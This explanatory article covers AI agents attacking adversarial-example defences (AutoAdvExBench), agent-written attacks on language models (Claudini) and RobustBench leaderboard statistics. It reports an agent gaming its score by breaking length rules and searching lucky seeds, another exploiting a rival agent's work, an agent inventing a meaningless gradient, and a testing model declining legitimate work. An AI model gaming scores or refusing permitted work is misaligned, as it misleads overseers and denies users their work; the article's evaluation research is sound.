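| FGSM works | 6 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Iterative attack works | 5 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 11 |
| Average robust accuracy | 72.7% | 76.6% | 78.5% | 67.2% | 63.5% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on 40 defences. On 20 it never produced a working function, and on another nine it could not make the function differentiable, so it reached the attack stages on only 11. Many defences process the image in ordinary Python code that is hard to convert into array operations. With some randomized defences, the agent wrote a correct function but rejected it because the outputs did not match exactly from run to run.

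At the third stage, the gradient was sometimes non-zero but useless. In one case the agent wrapped the defence's non-differentiable operation in a block and made up a gradient for it, the sum of the input pixels, which is unrelated to the class scores. The agent also never found a correct fix when a defence's gradients were obfuscated and pointed away from adversarial examples, which is the problem evaluators most need an expert to solve.

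Old software was another obstacle. Sixteen of the defences use version 1 of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, and no model broke any of them. The agents kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. Overall, 14 of the 51 defences were broken by at least one model, or 40% of the 35 that don't use version 1.

Models that reason at length before answering mostly did worse than other models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse with advice from o3-mini after every five actions than without it. Carlini and colleagues point to earlier work in which reasoning models needed a different agent design, so these scores depend on the surrounding software as well as the model.

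### Teaching exercises and research code

In the conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*, from July 2025, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) added results for Claude Opus 4 and for an ensemble of agents:

| Agent | Teaching exercises broken | Research implementations broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest ensemble | 87% | 37% |

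The 13% is approximate. The March version also gives this model's result as six of 51 (12%) and, in one caption, as nine (17%).

The agents' ranking depends on the kind of code they attack. Claude 3.5 Sonnet does better than 3.7 Sonnet on the exercises but worse on research code. It also nearly matches Opus 4 on the exercises, but breaks less than half as many research defences.

Carlini and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in the code. The weakness in a research defence may be among a thousand lines of unrelated code, whereas the exercises contain only relevant code. The failures at the first stage and with TensorFlow support this explanation.

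But the two groups also contain different defences. Several research implementations, including TRADES, use forms of adversarial training that may stay above the half-accuracy threshold under any attack. The agents reduced TRADES's accuracy from 85.4% on clean images to 57.2%, which counts as a failure even though the attack was clearly working. Some of the gap therefore comes from defences that are harder to break, regardless of code quality. A cleaner test would present the same defence in both styles.

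Several of the defences have well-known human or semi-automated evaluations, which allow a rough comparison. All figures are accuracies in per cent, and the earlier evaluations often used a different network or set of images:

| Defence | Clean | Lowest left by an agent in March 2025 | Earlier evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-WTA | 85.0 | 2.0 | 0 to 7.4 |
| Error-correcting codes | 89.0 | 62.9 | below 5 |
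| Neural ODE | 94.4 | 90.9 | 64.2 |
| Ensemble Everything Everywhere | 85.2 | 83.7 | 11 |
| DiffPure | 91.1 | no result | 46.8 |

The agents did as well as people on k-WTA. On the neural ODE they did far worse than unmodified AutoAttack, which had left accuracy at 71.28% on the leaderboard's version. An agent that ran AutoAttack first and then tried to improve on it would probably have avoided the worst of these results.

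Some of the 51 defences had published attacks that the models could have seen in training. However, when Carlini and colleagues gave the agent the attack paper, its success rate did not rise significantly. A more capable model could make better use of such a paper, so contamination may matter more in later tests.

### Newer models and audits run by AI

The models in these tests are old, and 37% doesn't show what agents could do in late 2026. Nobody seems to have published scores on the benchmark for later models. On a related task, exploiting flaws in smart contracts (programs that control assets on a blockchain), OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* reports 33.3% for GPT-5 and 71.0% for GPT-5.3-Codex, released just over six months later. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) cites a warning from Stanford's AI Index that tests meant to last for years now saturate within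 months. Breaking image defences requires different knowledge from exploiting smart contracts, but the agents' most common failures in 2025 were in ordinary programming, where progress has been fast.

The clearest example of an AI system doing the work of an adaptive attacker comes from attacks on language models. In *Claudini* (2026), coding agents received more than 30 published white-box attacks and a script that scored new ones under a fixed computing budget. They wrote, tested and revised their own attack algorithms, mostly without human help. The best of these algorithms succeeded every time against a language model adversarially trained to resist malicious instructions hidden in its input. The best earlier method succeeded 82% of the time, even after automatic tuning.

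The agents in *Claudini* mainly recombined published ideas and adjusted settings, and did much worse without the library of earlier attacks. Tramèr and colleagues also used existing techniques to break the thirteen defences they studied, and contributed the judgement of which technique fitted which defence, so relying on known ideas is less of a limitation than it sounds. *Claudini* argues that designers should claim robustness for a new defence only after it has survived attacks written by agents.

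For image classifiers, Carlini and colleagues cite a 2023 attack on the AI-Guardian defence, which Carlini carried out with help from a language model. No audit that an AI system did mostly on its own appears to have lowered the score of a RobustBench entry.

### What agents would change for a leaderboard

Auditing a defence with an agent is cheap. In the March tests, running the language model cost from \$0.51 per defence with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to \$3.74 with o1. At those prices, one attempt on each of the 98 robust models on RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 leaderboard would cost between \$50 and \$370. The agents needed 24 to 56 hours on a single graphics processor. That appears to be the total for the whole benchmark, which would mean roughly 20 to 45 minutes per defence.

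Those figures are for 1,000 images, and the agents often gave up early. A serious attack on all 10,000 would take longer. AutoAttack alone needed almost 12 hours for one mid-sized network, so computing time would probably cost more than the language model. Even so, the leaderboard's maintainers could afford to re-test every old entry whenever a better agent appeared, instead of waiting for a volunteer to take an interest in a particular model.

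Attacks by agents would hardly change the results for most RobustBench entries, because these are ordinary adversarially trained networks. Agents would be more useful on the few entries with unusual components and on the randomised and purification defences that RobustBench excludes. In March 2025 the agents did badly on several of these, including the neural ODE and DiffPure.

Successful attacks would be easy to verify from the saved images. For a deterministic model, this takes one pass through the network per image, a tiny fraction of the compute AutoAttack needs. A lower score that passes this check is valid regardless of how the agent found the attack.

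A failed attack is much harder to interpret than a successful one. AutoAttack runs the same search on every model, but an agent may have failed because it spent its time on a missing library function. If a leaderboard listed a defence as "survived an AI audit", readers might trust a score that nobody had properly tested. The leaderboard would also need the agent's logs, and perhaps a binarization test of its final attack. Carlini's website has a viewer for such logs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, which sorts them by defence and model.

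Agents can also cheat. In one *Claudini* run, the agent ran out of real improvements and began to game the score. It made its attack text longer than the rules allowed, searched for lucky random seeds and started new runs from its best earlier answer. Its score on the training example improved greatly, but the attack did no better on unseen examples. Another agent noticed a competing agent on the same machines and tried to build on its solutions. An agent attacking an image classifier could similarly break the rules by exceeding the perturbation budget, so the maintainers should keep the checking script and the original images where the agent can't change them.

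Other problems would weaken audits. In Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda of the security firm Dreadnode says that the model behind his company's testing agent sometimes declines legitimate work because it classifies the request as harmful. An operator can also choose a test that is too easy. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026), for example, uses FGSM as its main gradient-based test of robustness, but a network can withstand that single-step attack and still fail completely against PGD.

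## The top-ranked model: what 73.71% robust accuracy means

The model at the top of the main CIFAR-10 leaderboard is an adversarially trained network with no unusual components, so the agents in the previous section would find little to exploit in it. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained this WideResNet-94-16 at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and describe it in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Of the 10,000 test images, it classifies 9,368 correctly before any attack and 7,371 under AutoAttack. The attack therefore adds 1,997 errors to the 632 the model makes on unmodified images.

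The model ranked first on RobustBench in April 2026 and in the README by Croce and colleagues in May. Only a MeanSparse entry has a higher AutoAttack score, but it has ranked second since its correction.

### Where thirty points came from

The leaderboard's top score has risen since the model by Mądry and colleagues. The 2023 entry is by Zekai Wang and co-authors.

| Year | Model | Images added to CIFAR-10 | Clean | Robust |
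|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Mądry and colleagues, WideResNet-34-10 | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | Carmon and colleagues, WideResNet-28-10 | unlabelled photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Gowal and colleagues, WideResNet-70-16 | extra photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | Rebuffi and co-authors, WideResNet-70-16 | extra photographs | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | Zekai Wang and co-authors, WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |
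| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues, WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

About half of the gain came from better training methods. The leaderboard's best WideResNet-34-10 trained without added images has 58.04% robust accuracy, 14 points more than Mądry and colleagues' model with the same architecture. Most of the rest came from larger networks and more images.

The quality of the added images matters as well as their number. A WideResNet-70-16 from 2020 with no added images has 57.14% robust accuracy. Two from 2021 have 64.20% and 66.10%, the first with a million synthetic images and the second with 100 million. The 2023 network scored higher than both with 50 million images from a better generator, though its training method also differed.

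### Dividing the computation between network and data

This kind of training takes a lot of computation. Each training step costs as much as 27 forward passes through the network, compared with about three in ordinary training, mainly because the trainer first runs ten steps of PGD on every image. Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know how to split a fixed amount of computation between a larger network and more images. They trained eight sizes of WideResNet on up to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality and fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss on attacked test images:

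$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E .$$

$N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training images, and $E$ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited data. For synthetic images as good as real ones, the fit gave $A = 6.69$, $B = 9.89$, $E = 0.48$, $\alpha = 0.24$ and $\beta = 0.23$. $E$ is higher with worse images.

Computation grows with $N \times D$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are almost equal, so the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate. With four times the computation, both should roughly double. By this rule, the 2023 network was too large for its training data. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a smaller network, with less than a third as many weights, on more images. It scored 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the 2023 network.

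The top-ranked model used more computation. It has 366 million weights and was trained on 500 million samples, with one real CIFAR-10 image for every seven synthetic ones. The synthetic samples were drawn from 300 million different images, 100 million from each of three image generators. Training used the TRADES loss with $\beta = 5$ (the weight on stable outputs, unrelated to the $\beta$ above). Li and colleagues rarely saw gradient masking at such values.

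### A forecast ceiling near 90%

The same formula predicts how far this approach can go. Bartoldson and colleagues convert loss to accuracy with a straight line fitted to their trained networks:

$$\text{robust accuracy} \approx 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L .$$

With unlimited computation and perfect synthetic images, $L$ is 0.48 and the line gives 89.8%. With images from their best generator instead, $L$ is about 0.56, so the ceiling would be about 84%. They estimate that reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest graphics processors at the time. The top-ranked model took a little over $10^{21}$ operations.

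The exact ceiling is uncertain. A second formula, which treats image quality differently, puts $E$ at 0.52, which the same line converts to about 87%. None of the networks used to fit the line came close to 90%, either. The compute estimate is more convincing, because the compute required would be out of reach even if the exponent were far off. But both forecasts assume WideResNets and this training method, and Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that progress now depends on better algorithms and architectures.

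### What people see in the attacked images

A ceiling below 100% could mean that the formula is wrong, or that some of the attacked images no longer match their labels. To find out, Bartoldson and colleagues showed three members of their own team and the language model GPT-4 the 2,629 images that the model misclassified under AutoAttack. Each rater chose one of the ten classes and marked their confidence as low or high. The three people then did the same for the original images.

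On average, the people classified about 64% of the attacked images correctly, and GPT-4 got 44% right. Assuming the people would also have classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the forecast ceiling.

The attack did not cause all of the human errors. People's accuracy was about 25% lower on the attacked images than on the originals, which means they classified fewer than nine in ten of the originals correctly. CIFAR-10 images are tiny, and these were hard ones. The set also included the 632 images that the model misclassifies without an attack. AutoAttack normally skips such images, so up to a quarter of the images counted as attacked may have been unaltered.

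Bartoldson and colleagues therefore used a more careful rule to decide which attacked images still fit their labels. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters chose the original label or one chose it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, which is 27.7% of those that fooled the model and 7.3% of the whole test set. For 39% of the invalid images, most raters chose the same wrong label as the network. One example is a horse that looks like a dog after the attack. The rest of the invalid images showed no clear object.

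Without the invalid images, the model's score rises from 73.71% to 79.49%. This figure is probably too high. The raters checked only the images that the model got wrong, so removing some of them could only raise its score. AutoAttack is also not designed to keep the object recognizable. If it made a horse look like a dog, a smaller change might have fooled the model while leaving the horse obvious, and the image should then still count as an error.

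The study nevertheless gives much better evidence about the budget than the two pictures in Fort's lecture. RobustBench's budgets are supposed to leave the true label unchanged, but at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 they sometimes don't. A model with 100% robust accuracy would have to answer "horse" for some pictures in which people see a dog, so a perfect score isn't a sensible goal. But such pictures explain only a minority of the errors behind the 73.71% score. Even by the study's own count, people could recognize the images in 1,902 of the model's 2,629 failures.

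The share of invalid images may also depend on the model. According to earlier research that Bartoldson and colleagues cite, attacks on robust networks are more likely to fool people than attacks on ordinary ones. As models improve, a larger share of their remaining errors will probably be on images that people also misread.

### Is the attack too easy to detect?

Another objection to 8/255 is that a defender could simply detect such large changes. Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, attacked an ordinarily trained WideResNet-28-10 and passed the altered images to a simple detector. The detector uses a Fourier transform to measure how much fine and coarse pattern an image contains, and a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) then decides whether someone has altered it. On CIFAR-10 the results were:

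| Attack | Fooled the network | Fooled the network and escaped detection |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 95.1% | 0% |
| PGD | 99.3% | 0% |
| AutoAttack | 100% | 0% |
| C&W | 100% | 42.7% |
| DeepFool | 100% | 53.3% |

Lorenz and colleagues conclude that AutoAttack at 8/255 is unrealistically strong, and that a benchmark built on it could hinder the development of defences that would be useful in practice. They also found that the attacks became easier to detect as image resolution increased, so they doubt that results on CIFAR-10 apply to higher-resolution images.

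But PGD and even single-step FGSM were just as easy to detect, so the problem isn't specific to AutoAttack. C&W and DeepFool search for the smallest change that works, whereas the other three can use the whole budget even when a fraction of it would be enough. An undefended network can be fooled with a tiny change, so the table mostly compares attacks that minimize the change with attacks that don't. Lorenz and colleagues also tried AutoAttack with smaller budgets on other datasets and still found it easier to detect than the other attacks. But they did not test a robust network, which would force every attacker to make larger changes.

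The usual reply is that a detector is part of the defence, so a white-box attacker knows about it and can try to fool it too. Lorenz and colleagues attacked only the classifier. Earlier detectors, including the one Zimmermann and colleagues broke, did badly once attackers took them into account. The Fourier detector might do better, but it needs the same kind of test before anyone can rely on it.

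The detector also raises false alarms. If the test set contained equal numbers of altered and unaltered images, the published scores imply that the detector flagged about 8% of the unaltered ones. Rejecting that many unaltered images would be about as bad for a user as the drop in clean accuracy from adversarial training.

The human study is a better argument against 8/255 than detection by a program. The budget is meant to keep the label correct, and a program can easily detect changes that don't affect what people see.

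### Other norms, larger budgets and fog

A score at one budget tells us little about changes outside it. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, trained networks to resist $\ell_\infty$ changes of 4/255 and then attacked them under other limits. Several of their networks are on RobustBench's ImageNet leaderboard, including a convolutional ConvNeXt-B and a ViT-B, which is a transformer. The $\ell_1$ limit in the last row caps the sum of all the changes to the image:

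| Limit on the change | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|
| No change allowed | 75.90% | 76.30% |
| $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 (used in training) | 56.14% | 54.66% |
| $\ell_2$, 2 | 49.12% | 56.30% |
| $\ell_1$, 75 | 23.34% | 32.06% |

The leaderboard ranks the ConvNeXt-B higher, but the ViT-B is 7 to 9 points more robust under the two limits that neither network was trained for. Someone who doesn't know what kind of change to expect would do better with the ViT-B.

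Accuracy also keeps falling as the budget grows. The same ConvNeXt-B has 66.9% robust accuracy at 2/255, 56.1% at 4/255, 43.8% at 6/255 and 30.4% at 8/255. Singh and colleagues then trained it further at 8/255, which raised its robust accuracy at that budget to 33.2% but lowered its clean accuracy to 71.7%. Because robust accuracy declines gradually, the choice of budget largely determines whether the network's score looks good or bad.

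Visible changes to an image, such as fog, can cause errors without an attacker. In the README's tutorial, Croce and colleagues test four CIFAR-10 networks on 1,000 images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network classifies 74.4% correctly, while the three adversarially trained networks classify between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Fog is an unusually bad case for adversarially trained networks. Across all the corruptions on the leaderboard, the $\ell_\infty$ model by Rebuffi and co-authors averages 82.82%, compared with 73.46% for the ordinary network. Such an average can hide a serious weakness to one corruption, and a single $\ell_\infty$ score doesn't measure that weakness either.

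### Leads of a few images

In May 2026 the top two scores on each of the four leaderboards were:

| Leaderboard | First | Second | Lead in images | Standard error of the first score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | 73.71% | 73.10% | 61 of 10,000 | 0.44 points |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ | 84.97% | 84.33% | 64 of 10,000 | 0.36 points |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ | 42.66% | 42.25% | 41 of 10,000 | 0.49 points |
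| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ | 59.68% | 59.56% | 6 of 5,000 | 0.69 points |

The standard errors again treat the test images as a random sample of similar photographs. For the top CIFAR-10 model, the 95% range is about 72.9% to 74.6%. This range does not account for differences between training runs or for a weak attack, which can only make the score too high.

The paired test from the section on MeanSparse counts only the images that one model classifies correctly and the other gets wrong, because the rest don't show which model is better.

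Using this test instead of separate standard errors can change whether a result is convincing. The smaller network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained with as much computation as the 2023 model leads that model by 0.90 points, or 90 images. If we treat the two scores as separate samples, the standard error of the difference is 0.64 points, so the lead is 1.4 standard errors. If instead the two models disagreed on 1,000 images, with the new one right on 545 and the old one right on 455, the standard error would be about $\sqrt{1{,}000} \approx 32$ images. The lead would then be 2.8 standard errors and unlikely to be chance. RobustBench doesn't publish the real counts.

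Such a test is unlikely to show that the lead on ImageNet is significant. The top two models are both Swin-L transformers, from different research groups. A lead of six images would be significant only if the two disagreed on no more than eight of the 5,000 images, and separately trained networks surely disagree on far more. The lead of 0.12 points is also smaller than the 0.16 points by which a change of software version can move a model's clean accuracy. The second-placed model has slightly higher clean accuracy, 78.92% compared with 78.62%, so the ranking is not a good reason to prefer the first.

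### The cost in clean accuracy

The comparison of robust models with ordinarily trained ones by Bunzel covers 184 of the 186 robust models on the four leaderboards. For 94 of these he found no published accuracy for the same architecture and used a related one. The table gives the average loss of clean accuracy in percentage points:

| Leaderboard | All matches | Exact matches only | Number of exact matches | Compared with the best ordinary model |
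|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | 7.6 | 7.9 | 41 of 96 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ | 3.5 | 4.0 | 9 of 20 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ | 17.5 | 14.0 | 10 of 38 | 29.5 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ | 8.5 | 8.5 | 30 of 30 | 17.9 |

Excluding the approximate matches makes little difference on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 it makes the loss 3.5 points smaller. Only ten CIFAR-100 models have exact matches, and they may not be typical of the other 28. The last column is a poor measure of how much accuracy models lose in exchange for robustness, since the best ordinary models use different architectures and sometimes far more training data.

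It is hard to determine how much clean accuracy the top-ranked model gives up for robustness, because nobody has published the accuracy of an ordinary WideResNet-94-16. For the slightly smaller WideResNet-70-16, Bunzel uses an ordinary WideResNet-40-8 with 95.34% accuracy as a stand-in. The top-ranked model is 1.7 points less accurate than that stand-in and 5.8 points less accurate than the best ordinary classifier, which reaches 99.50%.

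The first figure is probably too low, because the WideResNet-40-8 is a much smaller network and was not trained on 300 million synthetic images. One robust model on the $\ell_2$ leaderboard beats this stand-in by 0.4 points, which reflects the stand-in's weakness more than any benefit of adversarial training. A fair comparison would train the same WideResNet-94-16 on the same images without attacking them.

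Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, came closer to this on ImageNet. They compared 11 adversarially trained networks with ordinary versions of the same networks, apart from minor modifications in some cases. Average clean accuracy was 74% for the robust versions and 82% for the ordinary ones, a loss of 8 points, close to Bunzel's 8.5. The robust versions also had larger differences in accuracy between the easiest and hardest classes. But they kept about half of their clean accuracy under FGSM and PGD attacks, while the ordinary versions kept about an eighth.
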